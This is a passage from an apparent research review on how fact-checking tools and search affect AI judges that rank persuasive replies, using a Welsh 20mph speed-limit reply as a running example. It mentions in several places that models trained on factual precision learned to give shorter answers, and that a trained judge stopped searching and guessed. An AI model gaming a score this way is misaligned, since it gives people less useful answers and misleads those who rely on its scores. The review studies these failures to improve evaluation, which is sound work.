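| Wales lowered its default limit from 30mph to 20mph in September 2023 | Wales 20mph default start date | Welsh Government: the change took effect on 17 September 2023 | Supported |
| Average speeds on the main roads monitored in Wales then fell by 8mph | Wales 20mph monitoring average speed before and after | Transport for Wales: speeds fell by 3.8mph | Contradicted |
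| Police in Wales recorded 1,469 collisions on 20mph and 30mph roads in 2025 | Wales police recorded collisions 2025 by speed limit | Welsh Government: 1,469 | Supported |
| That was 22% fewer than in 2022 | Wales collisions 20mph and 30mph roads 2022 | Welsh Government: 1,886 in 2022 | Supported |
| The lower limit caused the 22% fall | Did the 20mph limit reduce collisions in Wales; why are road collisions falling in Wales | Senedd Research: a bigger fall than in England or Scotland. OSR: be sceptical of confident causal claims | Not settled |
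| Scotland has no default 20mph limit | Scotland default speed limit built-up areas | Senedd Research: individual highway authorities decide | Supported |
| Collisions on 20mph and 30mph roads in Scotland rose by 1.5% between mid-2023 and the end of 2024 | Scotland collisions 20mph and 30mph roads 2023 2024 | Senedd Research: a rise of 1.5% | Supported |

Both claims about Scotland pass, although the reply leaves out England. Over that period, the change in Wales was 24 points better than in Scotland but only about 18 points better than in England. The procedure checks only what the reply contains, so it has no step for finding this omission.

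Some systems would give the wrong speed figure and the unsettled causal claim the same label. VeriScore combines "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single "unsupported" label because contradictions were rare. When annotators checked 320 claims against search results, they found 55% supported, 42% inconclusive and only 3% contradicted. FactSearch also has just two labels, and marks a claim as not factual when its sources conflict. Fang and Mackenzie argue that wrongly rejecting a true claim does less harm than accepting a false one.

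That may be reasonable for medical advice, but it suits political arguments less well because sources often conflict about them. A checker for persuasive replies should keep the labels separate so that the judge can distinguish a factual error from a stance on an open question.

Each verdict should also include its date, because official figures can be revised. The July 2026 update to the Welsh Government's *Police recorded road casualties by speed limit and severity* (2025), a regularly updated dataset, included revised estimates for two quarters of 2025. A reply can therefore quote an official number correctly and still fail a check a few months later.

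### Combining the verdicts

The simplest score is factual precision, F. The speed-limit reply has five supported claims out of seven, so F = 5/7, or 71%. If the developer leaves out the unsettled claim, F rises to 5/6, or 83%.

The score depends just as much on how the checker splits the reply. If it merged the two collision claims into one and the two Scottish claims into one, the score would be 3/5, or 60%. If it kept all seven claims and added five trivial ones, the score would be 10/12, or 83%. A judge should therefore compare two replies only if the same checker has split both in the same way, and even then a small difference may mean little.

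Factual precision also gives every claim the same weight. In one of Fang and Mackenzie's examples, the question is whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. The reply answers no, then gives densities that show the answer is yes. FactSearch flags the false claim but still gives the reply 60%, even though its answer is wrong. Fang and Mackenzie also report a stricter measure, which counts a reply as factual only if every claim passes. The speed-limit reply fails this measure, as would a reply with one slightly wrong date.

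Another problem is that a model can get perfect precision by saying very little. A reply that stated only when Wales changed its limit would score 100%. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to maximise factual precision learned to give shorter, less detailed answers.

SAFE and VeriScore deal with this by also rewarding the number of supported claims. Their measure, F1@K, combines precision P with a form of recall, R = min(S / K, 1), where S is the number of supported claims and K is the number needed for full marks:

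F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

If no claims are supported, the score is zero. Song and colleagues set K for each kind of text to the median number of claims that models made. For answers to ordinary chatbot users, K was 11. With that K, the speed-limit reply has P = 5/7 and R = 5/11, for a score of 0.56. Four more true claims would raise the score to 0.82, even if they were irrelevant, such as facts about the history of Welsh road signs.

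This makes F1@K a poor choice for persuasive replies. Replies with more claims already tend to be more persuasive, and a judge that uses F1@K would add to that advantage. Song and colleagues themselves question whether longer answers should always score higher.

Asking a model for more claims can also make it less accurate, as it seemed to in the persuasion experiments. Zhao and colleagues tested why. They had GPT-4o write biographies of different lengths, and precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. To see whether early mistakes caused later ones, they changed a fact in the first sentence, which had almost no effect on the rest of the biography. Precision fell more when the model stayed on one topic than when it moved between several, which suggests it was running out of facts it could state reliably.

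For a judge that compares persuasive replies, factual precision and a list of verdicts seem more useful than F1@K. The list shows which claims failed, so the judge can give the wrong speed figure more weight than a wrong date.

### How often checkers agree with people

Song and colleagues point out that Wei and colleagues evaluated SAFE only on biographies. Zhao and colleagues later tested it, also on biographies, against three annotators who could look up anything online. On 786 facts, SAFE matched the annotators' majority verdict 84% of the time, compared with 70% for FActScore. Many of FActScore's errors came from relying on one Wikipedia page, which often left out facts that were easy to find elsewhere.

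Zhao and colleagues' own system, BAFE, did better than both, at 89%. It checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only if Wikipedia doesn't support the fact. They think this works because a Wikipedia page gives more context than a search extract.

This is a simple form of curated evidence, meaning documents chosen in advance for their quality. For the speed-limit reply, the documents would be official statistics and the guidance on how to read them. The checker could settle the speed and collision claims from these, and would be less likely to rely on a politician's summary. But whoever picks the documents also influences the verdicts on disputed claims.

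Newer models have improved the results further. With GPT-5.2, FactSearch judged 93% of claims correctly in a test of 50 questions and answers. It was right about whether a whole answer was free of errors only 82% of the time, because one wrong verdict can make it misjudge the whole answer. If each verdict has a 93% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in the seven verdicts on the speed-limit reply is 1 − 0.93^7, or about 40%.

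Biographies and general-knowledge questions mostly contain facts that nobody disputes, so these figures may be too optimistic for political arguments.

### Why persuasive text is harder to split

A typical sentence in an encyclopedia names something and states a fact about it. Song and colleagues found that a sample of 200 claims extracted from biographies by FActScore's method averaged seven words. Claims from GPT-4's answers to requests for simple explanations averaged 12 words and often described how one thing led to another. Persuasive writing depends heavily on such connections and often leaves them unstated.

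The speed-limit reply explicitly claims that the limit caused the fall in collisions, and the checker marks this claim as unsupported. If the assistant had left that sentence out, many readers would still have inferred the same cause from the order of the other sentences, but the score would have risen from 71% (five of seven claims supported) to 83% (five of six). A checker can also try to extract implied claims, but it then has to guess what readers will infer.

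The hedged claim "The lower limit may have caused that fall" is almost impossible to disprove. A checker that keeps the "may" will probably mark the claim as supported, while one that drops the "may" will judge a stronger claim than the assistant made. Keeping the hedge is fairer to the assistant, but a reply full of hedged speculation could then score very well. The judge therefore needs to see both the hedge and the strength of the evidence.

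Questions and value judgements can also contain factual claims. In *Senedd Members reject Reform bid to scrap 20mph speed limits*, Groves reports that a Green politician asked in a debate whether a car journey that is "on average, less than a minute quicker" matters more than a child's ability to walk safely to school. A judge can check that figure even though the question has no true or false answer.

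The speed-limit reply also includes a factual claim, "saving drivers a minute", in a sentence that makes a value judgement. Transport for Wales compared 60 average journey times before and after the change, covering 15 routes in both directions, morning and evening. Journeys took longer in 57 cases, by more than two minutes in 13 of them, so "a minute" is too low for some journeys. A checker that drops the whole sentence as a value judgement will miss this.

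The reply's final question contains two assumptions, that people are being killed or badly hurt on the city's roads and that a lower limit would prevent it. The first is easy to check once the checker knows which city the user lives in. The second repeats the disputed causal claim in a form that VeriScore's instructions don't clearly cover.

An argument sometimes depends on a single word. In the same debate, a Reform UK politician complained that the policy had wasted public money. She said that Ynys Môn, a Welsh island county, had replaced nearly 700 road signs and later approved 22 of 25 proposals to restore 30mph limits. A checker could confirm both numbers from council records, but not whether the money was "wasted", since that depends on what the change achieved and how much people value it. If the checker leaves out that word, its report will include two supported figures but not the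 accusation.

A developer can limit the damage by having the checker list everything it dropped, with the original wording and the reason. The judge would then see the prediction, the value judgement and the final question alongside the seven verdicts, and would know that nobody had checked them.

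## Does search make the judge choose better?

In tests where one reply contains plain factual errors, a list of fact-checking verdicts usually helps the judge pick the better reply. But in the most relevant experiment, the gain was 18 points for a judge with simple instructions and 2 points for one with detailed instructions. The replies in that experiment also read more like encyclopedia entries than arguments.

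### How the verdicts reach the judge

The system that Findeis and colleagues built uses a model to assess whether a fact check would be useful for each reply. The model classifies whether the reply contains facts that a web search could check, whether it could come from a wiki page, and whether it is a maths solution or a word count. It also gives a confidence rating, from 0 to 5, that a search would help to pick the better reply. If a check looks useful for only one of the two replies, the system chooses with equal probability between using the fact check and leaving the decision to the ordinary judge.

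This rule works poorly for persuasive replies. One reply might argue for a 20mph limit with collision statistics, while the other appeals to children's safety without any numbers. Whether the statistics are checked would then depend on a coin flip, so the same pair could get a different winner on the next run. For persuasive replies, it seems better to run the check whenever either reply contains a checkable claim.

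The check follows SAFE, except that it keeps facts irrelevant to the question. A model reads the search results for each claim, decides whether the claim is true, and writes a short reason. The system puts a green tick or a red cross beside each claim and gives the judge the marked list, without the reasons or the sources. The judge also sees the question and both replies, with instructions to select the better text and take the tool output into account.

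There is no third mark for a claim that the evidence leaves unsettled. The judge also can't tell when the checker has misread a page, because it never sees the page. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on the model's reading of the search results. *EAVer* (2026), which trains a model to search for evidence and check long texts, describes cases where the model had found the evidence it needed but still gave the wrong label. A developer could give the judge the key sentence from each source along with the verdict, so that it could at least spot an obvious mismatch.

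### A test with planted errors

To test whether the report helps, Findeis and colleagues needed pairs of answers where they knew which one was better. They had GPT-4o mini answer 100 factual questions twice, mostly in about five sentences. They then changed one to three facts in one answer, such as a name, number or date, and left the style alone. If they noticed an obvious error in the other answer, they corrected it. In one pair, one answer gives the Leaning Tower of Pisa nine storeys and the other gives it eight, and the judge should pick the one with eight.

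The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the answer without the planted errors. Guessing would score 50%.

| Instructions for the ordinary judge | Ordinary judge | System with fact check |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: pick the better text | 63% | 81% |
| Detailed: write your own answer first, then compare | 78% | 80% |

Adding the fact check to the simple judge raised the score by 18 points, but rewriting the instructions raised it by 15 without any searching. The remaining difference between 78% and 80% is two pairs out of 100, which could easily be chance.

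The two scores in the right-hand column come from almost the same system, because the detailed instructions apply only when the system falls back on the ordinary judge. That happened for about 2% of these pairs. For the rest, a judge with short instructions read the fact-check report. The experiment therefore compares detailed instructions with a fact check, but hardly tests the two together.

Findeis and colleagues came closer to testing the combination when they gave GPT-4o a search tool and a code tool directly, without their system's fixed steps. They tried two sets of instructions, and accuracy didn't noticeably improve with either. With the detailed set, the model often failed to give its answer in the required format. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models are much better at using tools, so this result may not hold for them. Still, it shows that a developer has to measure whether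 a judge uses its search tool well.

Three human annotators also compared the pairs. They agreed with the known answer about 77% of the time when they preferred one response, but called 18% of the pairs a tie. If each tie counts as half right, their score falls to about 72%. The annotators weren't experts, and wrong dates are easy to miss, so the fact-checking system's lead over them is believable for this kind of error.

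Political arguments differ from these pairs. Each pair's answers cover the same ground in a similar style, so a judge can look for places where they disagree, but two political replies that argue opposite sides may share no claims. A judge could also check the planted errors against a reference work. Findeis and colleagues mostly chose pairs on which experts agree and avoided contentious topics, because it is less clear what a judge should aim for when experts disagree.

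A fact check can also lead the judge to choose the wrong response. On general chat and safety questions, where a check is rarely useful, the system fell back on the ordinary judge 74% of the time and lost less than 2 points of accuracy. Findeis and colleagues read 30 cases in which the system used a tool and chose wrongly. In nine of them, it had picked the wrong tool. Some involved harmful requests, where the better response was a refusal, but the system checked the facts and chose the more accurate answer.

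### A judge that learns to search

Hu and colleagues report a much larger improvement after training a judge to search. They made about 27,000 training pairs automatically. A model wrote a question based on a document, then answered it twice, once with the document and once from memory. They treated the answer written with the document as the better one.

The judge, a small model with 7 billion parameters, could search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical research. During training, it received a point for picking the better answer and another half point for using a suitable tool, but only if its choice was right. Without the half point, the judge stopped searching and guessed. When it could get credit for searching even after a wrong choice, it searched far too much.

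Hu and colleagues tested the judge on 2,000 new pairs made in the same way, alongside larger models that they told to use search but did not train. They also trained RM-R1, a judge without search, on the same pairs.

| Judge | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58% | 63% |
| RM-R1 | 54% | – |
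| RM-R1, trained on the same pairs | 68% | – |
| OpenReward, 7B | – | 91% |

Search helped every untrained model, but by only 2 to 9 points. Training helped much more. It raised RM-R1's score by 14 points without search, so part of the skill must be learning to recognize answers written from a document. Some answers have wording that shows how they were written. In one, evidently written from memory, the model begins by saying that "the provided information does not discuss" the topic and that it will rely on its own knowledge.

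Search probably explains much of the remaining 23-point gap between RM-R1 and OpenReward, though the two were also trained differently. The conditions favoured search because the judge could look in document collections much like those the questions came from, but a collection that contains the answer is rarely available for a political question.

OpenReward's lead mostly disappears on pairs that its makers didn't create. On RewardBench, a general test of judges, it scored 78%, while a judge without search but with 15 times as much training data scored 79%. OpenReward's rankings were still useful for training. A 7B model that learned from pairs it had ranked averaged 48.0% on three knowledge tests, up from 45.9%. The same model averaged 47.1% when it learned from RM-R1's rankings.

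A search doesn't guarantee that the judge will base its choice on the evidence. Hu and colleagues give an example in which OpenReward compares two answers about foreign influences on Romanian culture. It searches Wikipedia, finds a passage consistent with one answer, and picks that answer for being more detailed and specific, without identifying a false claim in the other. Favoring detail is worrying when the replies are meant to persuade, because models persuade people by adding more specific claims.

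### Do stronger judges still need evidence?

Models now have far more factual knowledge than GPT-4o did, but the three judges tested in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) were still much more accurate when they could see the source text. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. On a collection of claims with known labels, the judges scored between 57% and 59% without the source text and between 78% and 80% with it, where chance is 50%.

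One of their examples shows why. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant answered that the passages it had found didn't say. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it found a price range in one of them and flagged the answer.

Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the right document, whereas a search-backed judge has to find it. When they supplied a plausible but wrong document instead, the judge's false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Hiding the right document among ten irrelevant ones did less damage, lowering the share of errors found by 2 to 5 points. A bad search can therefore be worse than no search, particularly if it returns only one page, on a slightly different subject.

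The detailed instructions in the planted-error test may also work less well for arguments, because they make the judge write its own answer and use it as a reference. Kumar and colleagues found that a correct reference helped on questions with a single answer. For news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, placing a reference beside the source removed 82% of the precision that the source had added. A persuasive reply is more like a summary, since there are many good ways to argue for a speed limit.

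Results are also positive when judges do their own searching, though none of the tests isolates the choice between two persuasive replies. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to verify the work of AI agents, including research answers from Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The tools raised the average score by 0.13, to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That average also covers tasks where the judge inspected files, databases and office documents, so the gain from web search alone could be larger or smaller.

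*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) let small open models decline to judge when unsure. The aim was to judge as many short factual answers as possible while keeping wrong verdicts below 20%. On one set of questions, an 8B judge could rule on 7% of answers from memory and 82% with search. When the answers came from a stronger model, the figures were 22% and 47%. Search made the judges less certain in 14% to 29% of cases. That can be the right reaction to conflicting sources, but a judge that has to answer "A" or "B" cannot express that uncertainty.

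The newest models rarely repeat a false claim when they have the correct record. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, write rulings on 120 US Supreme Court cases. For each case, they changed one fact about its history in one lawyer's argument but left the correct version in the case file. Only 2.9% of the rulings stated the false fact as true. These are real cases, so the models may have remembered the facts rather than checked them.

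Far fewer rulings pointed out the error, 9% with basic instructions and 25% with instructions that spelled out a judge's duties. Claude Opus 5 did so much more often than the other models, at 53% and 84%. A judge that works around a false claim without mentioning it may not mark the reply down for it. A developer can reduce the risk by requiring the judge to list each contradicted claim before it chooses.

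### How much one false claim should count

The planted-error test doesn't require the judge to weigh accuracy against other qualities. Its two answers are about equally good apart from the errors, so the one with fewer errors is always better. Real replies differ in many ways at once. Suppose the speed-limit reply, with its wrong speed figure, competes with a reply that says only that Wales lowered its limit in 2023 and that collisions then fell. The short reply has higher factual precision, but it leaves out most of what a city would want to know.

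Findeis and colleagues give the judge no guidance on how much a cross should count, so it may simply count ticks and crosses. Xie and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked models to decide whether to accept scientific papers. The models saw three vague reviews that pointed away from the real decision and one specific review that pointed towards it. They followed the vague majority 48% of the time, but disagreed with the real decision only 31% of the time when they read the paper alone. Telling them to judge the arguments rather than count votes cut the 48% to 28%. Reviews aren't verdicts on claims, but a judge looking at six ticks and one cross could make the same mistake, and a similar instruction might help.

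At the other extreme, a developer can make accuracy come first whatever the other qualities. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, built a reward model that works this way, though it checks things like word limits by running code and does not search. It divides its criteria into hard rules, which a reply either meets or fails, and principles, which it scores from 0 to 100. The total is

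S = (number of hard rules met) + (average principle score) / 101

The second part is always less than 1, so it only affects the ranking among replies that meet the same number of hard rules. Suppose there are two hard rules, one of which is "no contradicted claims". A reply that breaks this rule but meets the other and scores 95 for quality gets 1 + 95/101 = 1.94. A reply that meets both rules but scores only 40 gets 2 + 40/101 = 2.40, so it ranks higher.

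Failing any reply that contains a false claim prevents good writing from making up for the error, but it requires a very accurate checker. Code can count words almost perfectly, while fact-checkers make mistakes. If a checker wrongly marks 5% of true claims as false, an accurate reply with seven claims has a 30% chance of failing (1 − 0.95^7), and one with 20 claims has a 64% chance. The rule would therefore favour replies that make fewer claims. Liu and Wang's model also treats a hard rule as broken when there isn't enough evidence to decide, so applying it to political claims would penalise replies for discussing unsettled questions.

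A more sensible approach is to ask how correcting the error changes the argument. In the earlier example about whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, correcting the false claim reverses the answer, so the error should decide the comparison. In the speed-limit reply, the correction changes a fall of 8mph to one of 3.8mph. The argument still supports the same conclusion, but the error led the reader to believe that traffic slowed by about twice as much as it did. The judge should lower the reply's rating considerably, but shouldn't automatically prefer a rival that says almost nothing. A wrong start date for the Welsh policy, such as August instead of September, should lower the rating very little.

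The judge should also consider how strong the evidence behind the verdict is. The speed figure contradicts the public body's own measurements, which are about as strong as such evidence gets. A cross based on one newspaper article deserves less weight. If a reply states an unsettled claim as certain, the judge can prefer a rival that presents it as uncertain.

A developer could instruct the judge that a reply loses the comparison if its conclusion depends on a contradicted claim, unless the rival reply has the same problem. For other contradicted claims, the judge would have to say how much each would mislead the reader. When the errors on both sides roughly balance, it could call a tie, as the human annotators did for nearly a fifth of the pairs. None of these experiments compared such instructions with a plain list of which claims passed or failed the fact-check. A developer could do so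 by planting errors in both central and minor claims, then varying how good the replies are in other ways.

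## How often the check is wrong on contested claims

A judge that marks a reply down when a checker contradicts one of its claims relies on the checker being right. Most tests of checkers use undisputed facts, but political arguments include more contested claims, on which informed people or credible sources disagree. A checker can mark a true contested claim as false (a false flag) or a false one as true (a missed error).

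In two 2026 tests on news and political claims, recent models caught most of the false claims but also flagged between a quarter and a third of the true ones. The false-flag rate is probably much lower for ordinary claims. But a persuasive AI can make dozens of claims in one conversation, so even a checker with a 10% false-flag rate will nearly always flag at least one true claim.

### A large test on political claims

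DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the US fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated since 2007. The models had to match PolitiFact's rating from six labels: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false, and "pants on fire", which means false and ridiculous. They could also answer "not enough information".

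The main measure was macro F1. For each label, precision is how often PolitiFact used the label when the model did, and recall is how often the model used it when PolitiFact did. F1 combines the two in the same way as F1@K. Macro F1 is the average of the six labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 1, and choosing labels at random would score about 0.16 on these claims.

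Answering from memory, the standard models scored between 0.1 and 0.3, so some did no better than guessing. Models that reason before answering gained only 0.06 on average. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but didn't help Gemini, which almost never cited a source. Models scored best when given curated summaries of PolitiFact's articles. The table shows the scores for some of the models, and the curated scores in it are from tests with six summaries per claim.

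| Model | From memory | With web search | With curated summaries | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's own verdict, and for 98% of claims the six summaries included the one about that exact claim. A model mostly had to find the matching summary and copy its label. The smallest model often failed even at that, but for the others the test shows little about how well they weigh evidence.

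Web search gave GPT-4o a similar advantage. GPT-4o cited PolitiFact's article on the claim it was checking in 46% of cases, and may have read the article in more, since 36% of its answers contained no links. No fact-checker will have written about a new statistic in a persuasive reply, so the test doesn't measure how well these models would do on new claims.

A database of past fact-checks is still useful because politicians and AI models often repeat the same claims. The models' low scores when answering from memory understate how useful they would be to a judge, because this test counts confusing "false" with "pants on fire" as an error, while a judge would treat both as contradicted.

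### Newer models and newer claims

DeVerna and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or earlier. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) built a newer checker from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 that could search the web when needed. They compared its verdicts with expert fact-checkers' verdicts on about 300 claims from AI answers about politics and current events. The averages they report imply that it caught about 77% of the false claims but also flagged about 27% of the true ones, and that roughly half of the claims it flagged were true.

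That may overstate the checker's error rate. The experts had instructions to mark a claim as false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and to mark ambiguous claims as true. A senior fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that the checker had flagged and the experts had accepted. In 60% of these cases, the flag was correct or pointed to a real problem. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. If the same share applied to the 300-claim test, the rate of clearly wrong flags would fall from 27% to about 11%.

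The true claims in the test were probably also harder than usual. When Wilde and colleagues ran the checker on about 12,500 answers from four chatbots, it marked only 1% to 4% of their claims as false, so it can't have been flagging 27% of the true ones.

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a similar test of GPT-5.4 on about 2,200 PolitiFact claims. The model estimated how misleading each claim was, and a cutoff for flagging claims was then chosen. At that cutoff, GPT-5.4 flagged 91% of the false and mostly false claims, but also 34% of the true and mostly true ones. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini flagged 48% of the true and mostly true claims. Some of these flags may be fair, since a true claim can still mislead.

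Both tests mix claims that are easy to look up with claims that aren't. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested only fresh facts, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC News reports. Of the six chatbots tested with search, four got more than 90% right. Turning search off lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points, so search works for new facts that a major outlet has reported. Accuracy was about 16 percentage points lower when chatbots had to answer without a list of options.

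The chatbots' accuracy fell sharply, to between 19% and 70%, when the researchers changed a detail in a question to create a false premise. The most easily misled model accepted it 64% of the time. A checker is in a similar position when it reads a false claim about a real event, which is another reason to leave the claimed figure out of the search query.

For many contested claims, the best evidence appears only after the claim is made. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how this affects accuracy on 2,513 real claims, excluding evidence from fact-checking sites. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, judged 78.2% of the claims correctly when it had only evidence published by the date of the claim, and 84.4% when it also had later pages.

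Some of that 6.3-point gap reflects missing evidence. For 54% of the claims, Lu and Setiawan found no page they could date to before the claim. Among the rest, later evidence raised accuracy by 3.1 points. Even 78.2% is a modest result, because the model got 75.3% right with no evidence, and about two-thirds of the claims in this collection are false.

### Why a correlation is not an error rate

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the accuracy of claims in their 2025 persuasion experiments. To validate it, they hired two professional fact-checkers, who counted the claims in 198 messages and scored their accuracy from 0 to 100. The fact-checkers' average accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's scores, and their average claim counts had a correlation of 0.87 with its counts.

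These correlations are strong, but they don't show how often the checker is wrong. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it can be high even when one set is consistently lower than the other. Suppose the professionals score four messages at 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the model scores them at 40, 50, 60 and 70. The correlation is 1. But Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate only if it scored above 50, and by that standard the model would reject two messages that the professionals accept.

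The validation also compared whole messages, so if the checker wrongly rejects one claim in a message and wrongly accepts another, the message's average may hardly change. The researchers chose messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a typical sample, where most messages are fairly accurate.

None of this undermines the finding that accuracy fell when models used the most persuasive prompt, unless the checker was harsher on those conversations for another reason, but the exact percentages are less certain. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same procedure in August 2026 and cites the same two correlations. A developer using such a checker on single claims would need to count its false flags and missed errors directly.

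### How often experts agree

Counting the check's errors requires knowing the correct answers, but experts often disagree about contested claims. In Wilde and colleagues' test, experts' agreement on whether a claim was true was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more (0.72) on whether a whole answer was politically neutral, a judgement they had detailed rules for.

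Most of the disagreements were about how strict to be. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could find the same government statements and still differ on whether they are enough to justify "most states".

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) describes similar results from Renault and colleagues, who had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts from the social network X. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, although *Asking Grok* (2026) puts the figure at about 54%. By this measure, Grok did nearly as well as another fact-checker would have.

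But the same level of agreement can hide different kinds of mistakes. If three professionals with different views disagree, their mistakes may partly cancel out over many claims. A single checker that is too strict with one side repeats the same mistake, so in training it would keep lowering the reward for that side's arguments.

Experts can also disagree about whether a claim is "half true" or "mostly false", so a model that differs from PolitiFact on this isn't necessarily wrong, even though DeVerna and colleagues treat PolitiFact's label as the right answer. For an AI judge, it matters more whether the checker rejects claims that most experts would accept.

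### Sources that lean left

The GPT search models in DeVerna and colleagues' test mostly cited fact-checking sites, news outlets and government pages. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, scored almost 99% of these sources as generally credible. As a group, the sources leaned left, even with PolitiFact excluded.

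The models or their search engines may favour left-leaning outlets, or reliable outlets may lean left on average, in which case a search for reliable sources would produce the same result. The measure of political lean may also have affected the result. The researchers scored each site by whether Democrats or Republicans shared its links on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, which describes a site's audience better than its content.

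Publishers' rules on AI access may also affect which sources a model can use. Suzgun and colleagues found that Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude never did. They suggest this is partly because the BBC restricts automated access and AI companies differ in how they comply. If outlets on one side of politics block AI companies more often, the model's sources will lean the other way even if the model has no political bias.

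Left-leaning sources don't necessarily lead to wrong verdicts, since left- and right-leaning newspapers report the same unemployment rate, for example. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) tested how much the choice of documents matters by steering a system based on Llama 3.1 towards evidence for or against each claim. About half of the documents changed, but the overall mix of verdicts shifted by 4% when the search favoured the claim and by less than 1% otherwise. This is reassuring, though individual verdicts could have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

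Who makes a claim can also influence the verdict. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) cites research showing that AI assistants rate posts by Republicans as less accurate. That research compares different posts, so it can't show whether the assistants were biased or the posts were less accurate.

AlDahoul and Zaki's own method avoids this problem by keeping the claim the same and changing only the description of the person posting it. They used it mainly to study occupations. None of the seven commercial models they tested was more doubtful of people in lower-status jobs, such as line cooks. But all seven doubted a claim more if fact-checkers had rated two of the person's earlier posts false.

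A speaker's past record may be useful evidence to a reader, but it doesn't make a particular statistic false. DeVerna and colleagues told their models who had made each claim, so the speaker's identity may have affected their results. A checker for persuasive replies can usually leave out the speaker, unless the claim is about what someone said.

### Countries and languages with less coverage

Checkers also make more mistakes when there is less relevant material to find. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, accuracy was 79% on questions from the BBC's Hindi service, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services. All the chatbots did worst in Hindi. Differences in the topics covered explain part of the gap, but the models also often relied on English sources for Hindi questions, and cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet.

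One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi report gave 7%, while English maritime sources gave 10% to 12%, apparently because they measured something slightly different at a different time. A checker that found only the English sources would probably mark the 7% figure as false. Across all languages, more than 70% of the chatbots' errors came from finding the wrong source or no useful source, and they usually read the right source correctly when they found it.

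*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) tested a search-based checker on 440 false claims and 400 true ones. The claims came from the United States, several Arab countries and six other countries, and native speakers had translated them into eight languages. The checker read five search results and decided whether they supported the claim. It was most accurate on claims about the United States. For other places, it was often most accurate when it searched in the local language, but its accuracy in Igbo, which has relatively few web pages, was low throughout.

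The researchers used the checker to decide whether Llama 3.3 70B should write an article based on each claim. The checker greatly reduced the number of articles based on false claims but also blocked many based on true ones. Khan and colleagues think it tended to reject a claim when it couldn't find clear support. Such a rule wrongly rejects true claims in places with little coverage.

A developer can reduce the problem by searching in the language of the place the claim is about, as well as in English. But error rates measured on US claims still won't apply to a reply about a local election in Nepal, so the developer has to test each country and language separately.

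### When to answer "not settled"

Khan and colleagues' checker had only two labels, so it had no good option when the search found nothing useful. With a third label, "not settled", the checker could reserve "contradicted" for cases where a source addresses the same claim, for the same place and period, and conflicts with it. It should use "not settled" if it finds no such source or if equally credible sources disagree.

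A verdict of "not settled" in both 2020 and 2021 would have avoided a well-known mistake by Facebook. Lu and Setiawan recount that the company removed posts in 2020 that said COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory, then allowed them again in May 2021 as the theory that the virus came from a laboratory gained serious attention. The evidence in 2020 didn't support the claim, but it didn't rule it out either.

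Models don't reliably use such a label when they should. DeVerna and colleagues told their models to answer "not enough information" if the summaries weren't relevant. The models often gave a rating anyway, and sometimes used the label when they had the right summary. This evidence is limited because the search failed for only about 3% of the claims. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Llama 3.1 had the opposite problem and declined to rule on nearly half of the claims when it had no outside evidence. GPT-3.5 had declined on only 1% to 8% in an earlier test.

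A developer can make the "not settled" label more consistent by requiring the checker to quote a sentence that supports or contradicts the claim, and applying the label automatically when it can't. The developer should also track how often the label appears, since a checker could avoid all mistakes by never deciding anything.

For claims like the one about the UN Security Council, it may help to give a separate verdict on each part. The checker could report that many governments have criticised the Council's structure, but that it is not settled whether they make up "most states". The judge would then have evidence that the claim has some basis but may be too strong.

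### What these error rates do to a long reply

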